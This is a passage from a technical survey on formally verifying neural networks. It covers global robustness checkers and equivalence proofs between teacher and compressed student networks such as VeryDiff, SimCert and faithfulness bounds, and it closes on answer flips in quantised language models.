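For certification, matching the teacher on the original image worked better than matching it on the altered image, the method favoured in the earlier comparison of distillation methods. When Melis and colleagues used the teacher's output on the altered image as the target, certified accuracy at 8/255 fell by 0.8 points and ordinary accuracy by 1.9. This is probably because a certificate requires a constant answer throughout the ball, while a teacher's confidences vary within it.

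The teacher's contribution is less clear. AD-CERT trains on the teacher's confidences, while MTL-IBP, a similar method, trains on the label. Over three seeds at 8/255, AD-CERT averaged a certified accuracy of 35.78% (standard deviation 0.15 points) and MTL-IBP averaged 35.05% (standard deviation 0.90 points). These spreads are far smaller than those in Le and Cao's work, so Le and Cao's warning does not carry over directly to networks trained for certification. But three seeds are too few to firmly establish a difference of 0.7 points. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the network with a certified accuracy of 66.04% in Ladner and colleagues' tests was trained with MTL-IBP and no teacher. It beats AD-CERT by about one point on certified accuracy and four on accuracy on unaltered images, so careful tuning may matter more than distillation here.

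### Global robustness

A local certificate covers the ball around one known input, but a controller in a car or aircraft will meet inputs that nobody has tested. Global robustness therefore lets both inputs vary. A network is globally robust over a region $\Omega$ if any two inputs in it that lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other give nearly the same output:

$$\|x - x'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ |s(x) - s(x')| \le \delta \quad \text{for all } x, x' \in \Omega$$

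The condition limits the change in a score $s$ because requiring the same class would be too strict. Any classifier that uses two classes in a connected region assigns different classes to some inputs that are arbitrarily close together. If every class's score changes by at most $\delta$, though, an input whose leading score exceeds the others by more than $2\delta$ keeps its class under any change of size $\varepsilon$ that stays in the region.

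The proof has to compare two runs of the same network, and bounding each run separately gives a loose result because it ignores how close the two inputs are. In the network with two neurons, let $a$ range from 0.7 to 1.3 and $b$ from −0.3 to 0.3, and take two inputs that differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. Interval bounds put each score between −0.2 and 2.2, which shows only that the scores differ by at most 2.4. If we track the differences between the runs instead, $a-b$ and $a+b$ can each change by at most 0.2, so the score can change by at most 0.4, which is still twice the true maximum of 0.2.

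RaVeN, an existing verifier, tracks the differences between two runs of a network but does no splitting. In August 2026 Fukuda and colleagues published SABRE, which runs RaVeN first and then applies branch and bound to the problems RaVeN does not resolve. SABRE splits on the sign of the difference between the two runs at a neuron. For comparison, they also built two versions that split on the sign of a neuron's input in a single run, as local verifiers do.

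| Task | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Extra with SABRE | Extra with single-run splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 230 | 42 | 67 | 9 and 12 |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 156 | 31 | 54 | 23 and 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 156 | 23 | 27 | 6 and 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 28 and 31 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 117 | 9 | 33 | 23 and 24 |

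RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 of the 817 problems, compared with 115 for RaVeN alone. When SABRE split randomly chosen neurons, it added 116 problems rather than 204. Much of the gain therefore depends on its rule for picking the neuron expected to tighten the bound most. On CIFAR-10, single-run splitting did better than SABRE overall. It was ahead when the two inputs were at most 1/256 apart (16 problems to 5) but behind at 3/256 (4 to 8). SABRE is also incomplete, because individual ReLUs may still be undecided after it has split every difference.

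For the image problems, robustness is "global" only over a region $\Omega$ that is a small ball around one picture, with a radius of at most 12/256, so a proof covers only pairs of slightly altered copies of that picture. The ACAS Xu problems have only five inputs and cover much wider operating ranges. Global robustness also doesn't require the network to be correct on any input, since a network that gives every input the same score satisfies it with $\delta = 0$.

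## Proving that a student agrees with its teacher

If a teacher and a student are both certified as locally robust on the same ball, and they assign the same class to the original input, then they agree throughout the ball. This method works only where neither network's predicted class changes. In the earlier example on the line, student B matches its teacher exactly, but neither network can be certified on a ball that contains their shared boundary at 0.1. To prove that such a pair agrees, a verifier has to compare the two networks directly.

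### Two kinds of equivalence

Write $g_t(x)$ and $g_s(x)$ for the logits of the teacher and the student, and $X$ for a region of inputs, such as a ball. The networks are ε-equivalent on $X$ if their logits always differ by less than a set tolerance $\tau$:

$$\|g_t(x) - g_s(x)\|_\infty < \tau \quad \text{for all } x \in X$$

(The ε in the name is this tolerance. It appears here as $\tau$ because $\varepsilon$ already stands for the radius of a ball.) The networks are top-1 equivalent on $X$ if they always choose the same class:

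$$f(x) = t(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in X$$

Distillation agreement is the share of test inputs whose balls meet this second condition, so proving top-1 equivalence on each of those balls would certify the measured agreement score.

A student's outputs can be close to its teacher's, and the student can choose the same class as its teacher, but neither property implies the other. If the teacher's logits for two classes are 1.00 and 0.99 and the student's are 0.99 and 1.00, the outputs differ by only 0.01 but the classes differ. If the student's logits are always ten times the teacher's, the two networks always choose the same class, but when the teacher's logits are 1 and 0, the student's are 10 and 0, a difference of 9. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, compared real networks, digit classifiers and their pruned copies, and found cases where one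 property held and the other did not.

Running both networks on an input is enough to confirm that they disagree on it, but deciding whether any such input exists is NP-complete. Proving that none exists is therefore coNP-complete. Researchers already knew this for ε-equivalence, and Teuber and colleagues proved it for top-1 equivalence. Their proof converts a verification problem for one network into a pair of networks that disagree only on inputs that solve that problem. In the worst case, comparing two networks is about as hard as verifying one.

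### Why separate bounds fail

Calculating the range of each network's output separately and subtracting one range from the other can overestimate how much the networks disagree, because it ignores that both receive the same input. Suppose the teacher computes $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and the student $\text{ReLU}(0.9x)$, with $x$ between −1 and 1. The teacher's output lies in [0, 1] and the student's in [0, 0.9], so subtracting the student's range from the teacher's gives [−0.9, 1]. A difference of −0.9 would require the teacher to receive an input of 0 or less while the student received 1. When both receive the same input, the difference is $0.1\,\text{ReLU}(x)$, which lies in [0, 0.1].

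In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) showed how serious this problem is by asking existing verifiers to prove that two identical copies of a network give the same output. To help the verifiers, they joined the copies into a single network that takes one input and outputs the difference between the copies' outputs. One verifier ran for several hours without an answer, and another could not have found the proof however long it ran. Joining the copies preserves the link between them only until the verifier reaches a ReLU that could be either on or off. The verifier then approximates that ReLU separately in each copy, and the approximation errors no longer cancel.

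### Tracking the difference

Paulsen and colleagues instead calculated bounds on the difference between matching neurons, layer by layer. Let $h_t$ and $h_s$ be the values that enter a layer in the teacher and the student, let $W_t$ and $W_s$ be the layer's weights, and let $\Delta = h_t - h_s$. After the weighted sums, the difference is

$$W_t h_t - W_s h_s = W_t\,\Delta + (W_t - W_s)\,h_s$$

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of the changed weights. If the layers also add constants, the difference between those constants is a third term. $\Delta$ is zero at the input, so if compression changed the weights only slightly, the first two terms stay small for at least the first few layers.

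A ReLU cannot move two values further apart, so the difference after it lies between zero and the difference before it. In the example, the inputs to the two ReLUs differ by $0.1x$, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1], so the outputs also differ by an amount in that range. Suppose a second layer multiplies the teacher's value by 2 and the student's by 1.9. The difference between the results is $2\Delta + 0.1h_s$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the ReLU outputs and $h_s$ is the student's ReLU output. This lies in [−0.2, 0.29]. Bounding each model separately gives [−1.71, 2], and the true range is [0, 0.29].

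Paulsen and colleagues' tool, ReluDiff, passed the test with identical networks in under a second. In a small example where they rounded a network's weights to whole numbers, bounding each network separately put the change in output between −25.76 and 22.93, while ReluDiff put it between −0.53 and 6.81. If the bounds are too wide to prove the property, ReluDiff checks a few specific inputs for a violation. If it finds none, it splits the range of the input variable that seems to affect the difference most and repeats the calculation on each part. On networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, reading digits and recognising human activities from phone sensors, it proved 745 of 842 properties, while no other tool in the comparison proved more than 413.

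ReluDiff often falls back on a plain range when it cannot tell whether a ReLU is on or off, which loses the link to the input. *NeuroDiff* (2020), the follow-up, replaces many of these ranges with linear bounds on the difference. VeryDiff, the tool that Teuber and colleagues built, uses zonotopes. A zonotope writes each neuron's value as a constant plus a weighted sum of unknowns that each lie between −1 and 1:

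$$c + g_1 e_1 + g_2 e_2 + \dots + g_n e_n$$

Some of the unknowns stand for the inputs, and the rest for approximation errors at the ReLUs. VeryDiff keeps one zonotope for the teacher, one for the student and one for their difference, and all three share the same unknowns. In the example with one neuron, the zonotope for the difference is $0.05x + 0.05e$. Its range is still [−0.1, 0.1], but later layers can cancel part of the expression because it contains $x$.

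Two matching ReLUs can each be on, off or undecided, which makes nine combinations. VeryDiff has to add a new error term to the difference in only three of them: when both are undecided, or when one is undecided and the other is on. When the final bounds are too wide, it splits the region in half and tries again.

### How much VeryDiff can prove

Teuber and colleagues tested ε-equivalence on networks that other researchers had pruned. Pruning removed 5% to 30% of the neurons from the ACAS Xu networks and 5% from the MNIST network, which has two layers of 100 neurons. Each test covered one region of inputs, and each tool had two minutes per test to prove equivalence or find a counterexample.

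| Networks and tolerance | Questions | VeryDiff, proved / refuted | α,β-CROWN, proved / refuted | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 0.05 | 306 | 150 / 153 | 121 / 150 | 15 |
| MNIST, 1.0 | 701 | 352 / 62 | 175 / 110 | 517 |

The speedups cover only the questions that both tools solved. The MNIST speedup is probably too high, because α,β-CROWN's settings made it spend 80% of its time refining bounds on individual neurons. All the tools ran on a single processor thread, although α,β-CROWN can use GPUs. The number of proofs is a better guide, and VeryDiff proved twice as many on MNIST. It found fewer counterexamples there, probably because α,β-CROWN starts with an attack.

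To isolate the effect of tracking the difference, Teuber and colleagues also ran VeryDiff without this tracking. This version proved 149 properties instead of 150 on ACAS Xu, but 23 instead of 352 on MNIST. A verifier can make up for loose bounds by splitting the input region many times, which works for the five inputs of ACAS Xu but not for the 784 pixels of MNIST.

VeryDiff also beat NeuroDiff, though by a smaller margin. This comparison used a slightly weaker property, which usually limits only the change in the predicted class's score. On MNIST networks with up to three layers of 1,024 neurons, VeryDiff proved 457 of 1,089 properties and NeuroDiff proved 410.

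Retraining a network after pruning makes the proofs harder because it changes the remaining weights. Teuber and colleagues removed 21% or 51% of the weights from MNIST networks and retrained them until they recovered nearly all of their accuracy. VeryDiff proved agreement in 484 of 3,200 test cases, refuted it in 310, and left about three quarters undecided. It proved agreement in 106 cases when it did not track the difference between the two networks.

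### Requiring the teacher to be confident

Tracking the difference takes extra computing time and does not help VeryDiff prove top-1 equivalence. On the pruned MNIST networks, VeryDiff proved 885 of 1,199 top-1 properties with tracking and 895 without it. On the retrained networks, it proved 1,401 of 2,400 with tracking and 1,433 without it.

A bound on the difference between the teacher's and student's logits cannot prove top-1 equivalence if the region contains inputs where the teacher is close to a tie. Define each network's lead over another class as its logit for the teacher's chosen class minus its logit for that other class. Suppose the bound shows that the student's lead is never more than 0.3 below the teacher's. Where the teacher leads every other class by at least 0.5, the student must choose the same class. Where the teacher leads some class by only 0.1, the student's lead could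 be −0.2, so it could choose a different class. Top-1 equivalence requires agreement on every input in the region, including these near-ties. If the region contains no near-ties, separate bounds on the two networks are often enough.

Teuber and colleagues therefore proposed δ-top-1 equivalence, which requires the student to choose the teacher's class only where the teacher's confidence is at least $\delta$. Every other class then has a confidence of at most $1-\delta$. The gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their confidences, so the teacher's lead over every other class is at least

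$$\ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

A model's lead is zero at a confidence of 0.5, about 2.2 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99. If the student's lead is never 2.2 or more below the teacher's, the student matches every answer the teacher gives with at least 90% confidence, however confident the student is. Ma and Ying set the same requirement by using a teacher that answers "uncertain" below a confidence threshold, and Teuber and colleagues added a way to prove that a student meets it.

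The verifier checks how far the teacher's top logit leads the others instead of checking the teacher's confidence. This check is exact for two classes but too strict for more. With five classes, the top logit can lead each of the others by 2.2 when the teacher's confidence is only 0.69. The verifier may then report a disagreement at an input that the definition excludes, and it has to keep searching.

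The main test used small networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where the hardware has to decide almost instantly. Teuber and colleagues pruned 10% to 50% of the neurons, retrained the networks briefly, and checked whether they agreed with the originals over regions of up to three standard deviations in every input, far larger than a ball around one example. Of 1,600 cases, 1,427 had counterexamples, many of them from networks whose accuracy had fallen from about 75% to below 50% after pruning. VeryDiff proved agreement in 77 of the remaining 173 cases and α,β-CROWN in 18. On the cases that both tools solved, VeryDiff had a median speedup of 325 times.

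VeryDiff proved 73 properties even without tracking the difference, so most of that lead over α,β-CROWN has another source. Tracking mainly saves time, making VeryDiff up to 677 times faster at a threshold of 0.99. For one network, it also let VeryDiff complete a proof at the more useful threshold of 0.9 in 300 seconds. Without tracking, VeryDiff ran for ten minutes, split the region four times as often and covered only 19% of it. At thresholds very close to 1, the advantage disappears because few inputs remain to check.

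A proof of δ-top-1 equivalence covers few inputs if the teacher is rarely confident, and it requires the student to copy the teacher's confident mistakes. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) considers a weaker condition for the global robustness of one network, in which two nearby inputs must receive the same class only if the network is confident about both. A similar condition for equivalence would require the student and teacher to agree only where both are confident. This would suit a company that sends the student's low-confidence answers to a person.

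### Faithfulness bounds

Lamb and colleagues' maximum confidence gap is a counterpart of ε-equivalence that uses confidences instead of logits. A search can only find a lower limit on this gap, but Lamb and colleagues also calculated a proven upper limit, which they call a faithfulness bound. They did this by finding the range of each network's confidences and comparing the extremes.

Suppose there are two classes, and that within the ball the teacher's lead for "3" is between 2 and 4 and the student's is between 1 and 3. The teacher's confidence in "3" is then between 0.881 and 0.982, and the student's is between 0.731 and 0.953. The faithfulness bound is the widest gap these ranges allow, 0.982 − 0.731 = 0.251. If the student's lead is always exactly 1 below the teacher's, the true maximum gap is 0.150, which occurs when the teacher's lead is 2 and the student's is 1.

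These are separate bounds again, with the weakness that Paulsen and colleagues exposed. For a student identical to its teacher, the faithfulness bound is not zero but the full width of the range calculated for the confidences. More generally, let the calculated confidences for one class lie in $[L_t, U_t]$ for the teacher and $[L_s, U_s]$ for the student. If the faithfulness bound is $d$, then $U_t - L_s \le d$ and $U_s - L_t \le d$. Adding the two gives

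$$(U_t - L_t) + (U_s - L_s) \le 2d$$

A small faithfulness bound is therefore possible only if both networks' confidences are nearly constant in the ball. Even a student that closely follows its teacher gets a poor bound if the teacher's confidence varies widely there.

The table gives averages over the test images. In each pair, the first number is the gap the search found and the second is the faithfulness bound.

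| Data set and radius | Standard student | Faithful student |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.05 | 0.060 / 0.179 | 0.041 / 0.094 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.106 / 0.731 | 0.061 / 0.248 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 0.258 / 0.999 | 0.118 / 0.884 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4/255 | 0.099 / 0.215 | 0.060 / 0.123 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 8/255 | 0.155 / 0.617 | 0.089 / 0.322 |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 0.282 / 0.671 | 0.187 / 0.474 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.388 / 0.983 | 0.245 / 0.864 |

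Confidences lie between 0 and 1, so a bound close to 1 is almost uninformative. The bounds grow much faster with the radius than the gaps that the search found. When the radius on MNIST rises from 0.05 to 0.2, the faithful student's measured gap roughly triples, while its bound increases more than ninefold. Most of the bound's increase probably comes from looser bounds rather than real disagreement, though only a better verifier could confirm this.

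Lamb and colleagues regard the bounds as the more reliable way to compare students because they do not vary with the choice of attack. However, the bounds also reflect how easy each network is to bound. On Fashion-MNIST at 8/255, the bound is smaller for the faithful student (0.322) than for the RSLAD student (0.341), but the search found a larger gap for the faithful student (0.089) than for the RSLAD student (0.081). The proofs give a tighter guarantee for the faithful student, but they do not show that it is closer to the teacher.

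### When similar confidences guarantee the same class

A faithfulness bound limits the gap in confidence, but a user may need to know that the class is the same. Suppose no confidence differs by more than $d$ anywhere in the ball. Let $i$ be the teacher's chosen class and $j$ any other. The student's confidence in $i$ is at least $p_i - d$, and its confidence in $j$ is at most $p_j + d$, so

$$q_i - q_j \;\ge\; (p_i - p_j) - 2d$$

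If the teacher's confidence in its chosen class exceeds its confidence in every other class by more than $2d$ throughout the ball, the right-hand side is positive, so the student chooses the same class as the teacher at every point in the ball. The factor of 2 is necessary. For example, when $d = 0.1$, a teacher with confidences of 0.59 and 0.41 has a lead of 0.18, which is less than $2d = 0.2$. Its student can then have confidences of 0.49 and 0.51 and choose the other class.

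The condition must hold throughout the ball, not only at the original input. A teacher that meets it never comes close to changing its answer there, so the rule cannot prove agreement in a ball where both networks change their answers together.

*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses the same rule for logits, in the opposite direction. It certifies a pruned network, which is easier to verify, and transfers the certificate to the original if the pruned network's lead is more than twice the largest difference between the two networks' outputs.

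For the faithful students, the rule gives very different results at different radii:

- On MNIST at 0.05, the average bound of 0.094 requires a lead of 0.188. A teacher that is more than 59.4% confident always has such a lead, so the bound is usable.
- On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, the average bound of 0.474 requires a lead of 0.948, which usually means a confidence of about 97% throughout the ball. A teacher that misclassifies more than a third of unaltered test images is unlikely to be that confident very often.
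- On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the average bound of 0.864 requires a lead of 1.728. No lead can exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing about the class.

The rule uses each image's own bound, so these averages are only a guide. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, the bounds have a standard deviation of 0.182, so some images have bounds well below the average. At 8/255, the search found an average gap of 0.245. If a perfect verifier lowered the bound to that level, the required lead would be 0.49 and the rule would be useful again.

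The rule also links the two properties that VeryDiff proves. If every logit differs by less than 1.0, the student agrees with the teacher wherever the teacher's top logit leads by at least 2, which includes every input on which the teacher is at least 88.1% confident. Each of the 352 proofs of ε-equivalence for the pruned MNIST network therefore also shows that the pruned and original networks assign the same label wherever the original is at least 88.1% confident.

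### Agreement for a stated share of inputs

All of these proofs fail if a single input in the region breaks the condition. In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) argue that this is too strict for many compressed networks, and that a user may want to know whether the outputs diverge on 0.5% of inputs or on 10%. Their method proves that the outputs differ by at most $\tau$ on at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the region.

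SimCert begins like NeuroDiff, by calculating two linear functions of the input, one always below the difference between the networks and one always above it. It then treats the input as random and limits the chance that the upper function exceeds $\tau$ or the lower one falls below $-\tau$. For this it uses Bernstein's inequality. If a random quantity $Z$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and never strays more than $M$ from its mean, then

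$$\Pr\big[Z - \mathbb{E}[Z] \ge u\big] \;\le\; \exp\left(-\frac{u^2}{2\sigma^2 + 2Mu/3}\right)$$

PROVEN, an earlier method for single networks, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the range of $Z$ but not its variance. A network and its compressed copy usually differ by a small, steady amount, so the variance is low and Bernstein's inequality gives a better guarantee.

In Li and colleagues' example, a single input variable $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the lower and upper linear functions are $0.09x - 0.45$ and $0.03x + 0.40$, and the tolerance is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees agreement on at least 13.9% of inputs, and Bernstein's on at least 23.6%. Direct calculation from the two functions guarantees at least 77.8%, because the upper one never exceeds 0.43 and the lower one stays above −0.5 whenever $x$ is above about −0.56. The general inequalities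 can therefore greatly underestimate agreement, though direct calculation is harder with thousands of input variables.

The largest test used CIFAR-10 networks with five layers of 2,048 neurons. Li and colleagues pruned 1% to 15% of each network and allowed 30 randomly chosen pixels to vary. They measured the largest radius at which each method could prove that the outputs stayed within the tolerance.

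| Pruned | Tolerance | Radius for every input (NeuroDiff) | Radius for 99.99% of inputs (SimCert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.439 |

Allowing the models to disagree on one input in 10,000 increases the radius by 9% to 20%. That failure rate may be acceptable if the variation is random, such as sensor noise. But an attacker does not choose inputs at random, and a ball that passes at 99.99% can still contain inputs on which the models disagree. SimCert's guarantee therefore cannot replace a proof of top-1 equivalence where there may be an attacker.

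### Reusing the teacher's proof

Sometimes a company has already proved a specific property of the teacher, such as that an aircraft controller never gives a certain instruction in a certain situation. It then needs to prove the same property of the student, which can differ from the teacher in other ways. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) uses the teacher's proof to shorten the search for the student's.

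The verifier splits on one ReLU after another, as in branch and bound, and abandons a branch when its assumptions about which ReLUs are on or off contradict each other or the property can no longer fail. MUC-G4 reduces the assumptions of each abandoned branch to a minimal unsat core, a set of assumptions that is contradictory but would not be if any one were removed. For example, if a branch is based on the assumptions that three neurons are off, but the first assumption alone is enough to rule it out, the core is just that assumption, and the verifier can skip every other branch that contains it.

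To verify the compressed network, MUC-G4 first checks which of the old cores are still contradictory. It can then skip every branch that contains one of those and search the rest. If the teacher had a counterexample, the search starts near it. An old core that is no longer contradictory wastes time but cannot make the result wrong, because the verifier checks each core again before using it.

Most cores remain valid after quantisation. On the ACAS Xu networks, 17% of the proofs carried over completely, and in another 77% at least 95% of the cores were still valid. Pruning invalidates more cores. After Li and Li removed 20% of the connections from small MNIST networks, only 47% of the proofs kept at least 80% of their cores, and 17% kept less than 20%. The average speedup was 14.1× on ACAS Xu and 9.2× on MNIST, although three of the MNIST problems took much longer with the old proof than without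 it. Li and Li compared MUC-G4 only with their own basic solver, so these speedups do not show that it is faster than verifying the new network from scratch with a tool such as α,β-CROWN.

### Network size and students with a new architecture

The networks in these experiments are tiny by current standards. The table lists the largest networks each method has handled, measured by number of ReLU neurons.

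| Method | What it proves | Origin of the student | Largest networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff, ε-equivalence | Logits differ by less than a tolerance | Pruned, sometimes retrained | 3,072 neurons |
| VeryDiff, δ-top-1 | Same class where the teacher is confident | Pruned, sometimes retrained | 160 neurons, with at most 16 inputs |
| Faithfulness bounds | Limit on the gap in confidence | Distilled, with its own architecture | 208 neurons (teacher) and 120 (student), or small convolutional networks |
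| SimCert | Outputs within a tolerance for a share of inputs | Pruned or quantised | 10,240 neurons, with 30 pixels varying |
| MUC-G4 | A property already proved for the teacher | Pruned or quantised | 300 neurons |

ReluDiff also handled the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons, and NeuroDiff ran on networks as large as SimCert's. The size of the input region a proof covers matters as much as the size of the network. VeryDiff's δ-top-1 proofs are for very small networks but can cover most of the inputs those networks will receive, while the proofs for large networks cover only slight changes to one image.

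Only the faithfulness bounds have been worked out for a student whose architecture differs from its teacher's. They bound each network separately. The methods that track the difference between the networks have to pair each teacher neuron with a student neuron and subtract their outputs. Quantisation keeps every neuron in place, so the pairs already exist. For a pruned student, SimCert and VeryDiff can replace the missing neurons with dummy neurons that always output zero, so that the layers line up again. A separately designed student, with its own number of layers and random starting weights, has no natural pairing with its teacher.

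Padding could make the shapes match, but it would not make neurons in the same position compute the same function. Suppose a teacher's hidden neurons compute $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$, and its output is the first minus the second, which equals $x$. A student computes the same two values in the opposite order and subtracts the first from the second, so its output is also $x$. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, plain intervals give each output a range of [−1, 1], so separate bounds put the difference in [−2, 2]. Tracking the difference between neurons in the same position gives a looser bound of [−4, 4], because $W_t - W_s$ is twice as large as the weights themselves.

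Swapping the student's neurons back would solve this case. Yang and colleagues showed that a fully trained student can contain a counterpart for each teacher neuron, which suggests that a verifier might pair neurons by what they compute. But their proof is for two-layer networks, and a student with fewer neurons than its teacher cannot have a separate counterpart for each one. In Teuber and colleagues' experiments on small networks that classify grains of rice, the advantage of tracking also shrank as retraining and heavier pruning made the weights differ more, and it was smaller with four layers than with two.

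Distilled students also probably disagree with their teachers more often than lightly pruned copies of those teachers do. No verifier can prove that a student and teacher agree throughout a ball of inputs if a search has already found a disagreement there.

If the set of possible inputs is small and finite, we can check whether a student and teacher agree by running both on every input, whatever their architectures. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses this approach to verify parts of transformers, the type of network behind language models. If a part is too complex to translate into logic, the method checks a simpler substitute against a complete list of the part's outputs, then proves that a readable program always matches the substitute. If both steps cover every input in the set, the program matches the original part on all of them.

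Rounding is as much of a problem for these proofs as for proofs about one network. Teuber and colleagues warn that no equivalence verifier available to them fully accounted for rounding errors, so they left quantised networks out of their tests. Rounding errors in a pruned network are usually tiny compared with the effect of the missing weights, but in a quantised network, rounding is the change that the proof is supposed to cover.

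A company that wants proofs about its student should therefore plan for them before choosing the student's architecture. If the student is made by pruning the teacher and retraining it lightly, its neurons still pair with the teacher's and its weights stay close, so tracking the difference between the two networks still works. Teuber and colleagues also suggest making networks wider instead of deeper, because approximation errors build up from layer to layer. For a student with a new architecture, the realistic options today are to bound each network separately in small balls, to check every input if there are few enough, or to report an agreement score from a strong attack, which is evidence but not a proof.

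## Applying the definitions to language models and human overseers

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary before adding one to the text. A program can easily check whether two answers from image classifiers match, but comparing two written replies is harder because they can use different words and mean the same thing, or differ by a single "not" and mean opposite things. Most requests also have many acceptable replies, so there is rarely one correct answer to serve as the ground truth.

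Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, define robustness by the largest change in output that an attacker can cause:

$$\max_{x' \in C(x)} d\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

Here $C(x)$ is the set of permitted alterations of $x$, and $d$ measures how far apart two outputs are. This definition replaces the yes-or-no comparison in the prediction-change definition with a distance. For a classifier, $d$ is 1 if the classes differ and 0 if they match. For written replies, no standard distance captures meaning. $C(x)$ is also hard to define, because people who attack chat models can usually type whatever they like. A limit on the number of changed words would not work as a perturbation ball, since deleting one word can reverse a request.

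Researchers replace the missing comparison in one of two ways. A person or another model can judge whether the reply is acceptable, which is the nearest equivalent of comparing it with the ground truth. Alternatively, a program can compare the reply with a reference model's reply. The reference model is often the same model before compression, in which case it is the teacher and the compressed copy is the student.

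### Equal accuracy, different answers

With multiple-choice questions, a language model again has a fixed list of classes. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues used such questions in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) to compare compressed chat models with the originals. They applied six 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation schemes to five Llama 2 and Yi models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. They then counted flips, meaning questions that only one of the two versions answered correctly.

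Across seven benchmarks, quantisation changed accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Answers to harder questions flipped more often. One 4-bit scheme flipped 8–16% of answers on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 3–6% on the easier PIQA. Only one 8-bit scheme left nearly every answer unchanged.

Counting flips requires the correct answers, and the count omits disagreements in which both versions are wrong. When Dutta and colleagues included those, the MMLU total rose by 43%. They used unaltered questions, so the flip rate is a lower limit on disagreement at radius zero, before any attack.

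Two models can have the same accuracy with far more flips than this. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) show in *The Illusion of Equivalency* that when two models both have accuracy $\alpha$, the share of questions both answer correctly can be as low as $\max(0, 2\alpha - 1)$. At 60% accuracy that share is 20%, so up to 80% of answers could flip.

The flips nearly cancel out, which is still odd because, on a question with four options, a right answer can go wrong in three ways but a wrong answer can become right in only one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. For the largest Llama 2 model on MMLU, the gap averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. A 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

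Suppose such a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Compression makes 30 of those answers wrong and changes about 53 of the 400 wrong answers. If a third of those 53 change to the correct option, 18 become right. Accuracy falls by only 1.2 points, although 48 answers have switched between right and wrong. In practice, more than a third usually change to the correct option, so accuracy falls even less.

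To see whether users would notice the effects of compression, Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 score replies to 80 two-part questions. After compression, the largest Llama 2 model's score fell from 7.43 out of 10 to between 6.80 and 7.23, depending on the compression scheme. But the 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 6.52 to 6.86 under one scheme. They attributed such gains to noise in GPT-4's scoring, which could also explain some of the losses. When they read the replies themselves, they found more mistakes after compression. For example, the 4-bit model included books from 1954 when asked to list only those published after 1980. They describe this reading as subjective and treat flips as a warning that behaviour has changed, which may or may not matter for a given task.

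### More changes do not always mean worse answers

Later work confirms that flips are common but weakens the link with quality. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate flips into leapfrogs, where only the compressed model is right, and drops, where only the original is. If $V$ is the total number of flips on $N$ questions and $g$ is the share that are leapfrogs, then

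$$\text{compressed score} = \text{original score} + \frac{V(2g - 1)}{N}$$

If 40 flips on 500 questions consist of 22 leapfrogs and 18 drops, the score rises by 0.8 points, and if the numbers are reversed, it falls by the same amount. A measure of distance from the original can estimate $V$, but the score also depends on $g$.

They tested this on 28 compressed versions of one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and 41 of another, Devstral-Small-2-24B. Across all versions, those with a higher KL divergence from the original tended to have lower benchmark scores (rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86). Among the versions closest to the original, which are the ones someone choosing a version would consider, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically significant. Among these versions, the divergence still correlated with the number of flips (0.94 and 0.55). The share of tokens on which a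 compressed version and the original ranked the same token first was no better than the divergence at ranking quality.

The correlation collapses among the closest models partly because Nikolić and colleagues chose the cutoff for "closest" so that the correlation below it was not significant. In a separate test that avoids this problem, they paired one compressed Qwen model with each of five others and looked at coding problems that only one of the pair solved. The model with the lower divergence on a problem was the one that solved it only 42–49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Nikolić and colleagues work at ByteShape, which produced the model common to all the pairs, so they have an interest in showing that low divergence isn't the only measure of a good model.

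The same pattern appears in tests of social bias. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026), between 13% and 21% of responses flipped on three tests, even where the overall bias score did not change significantly.

Some of the disagreement in such counts may be unrelated to the teacher. When a model receives text it has processed before, the software can reuse stored intermediate results or compute them again. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that each method gave consistent answers when repeated, but the two methods often disagreed once the model was quantised. Of the 20 answers whose correctness changed, 13 were right only with reuse and 7 only with recomputation, a split that chance could easily produce. A fair comparison of student and teacher should therefore first measure how often each model gives different answers to the same input.

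### Comparing free text token by token

For longer replies, the usual method is teacher forcing. The original model generates a reply, and the compressed model predicts each token of that reply from the tokens before it. A program records whether each prediction matches the original model's token. Because both models predict from the same preceding text, an early difference can't cause later ones.

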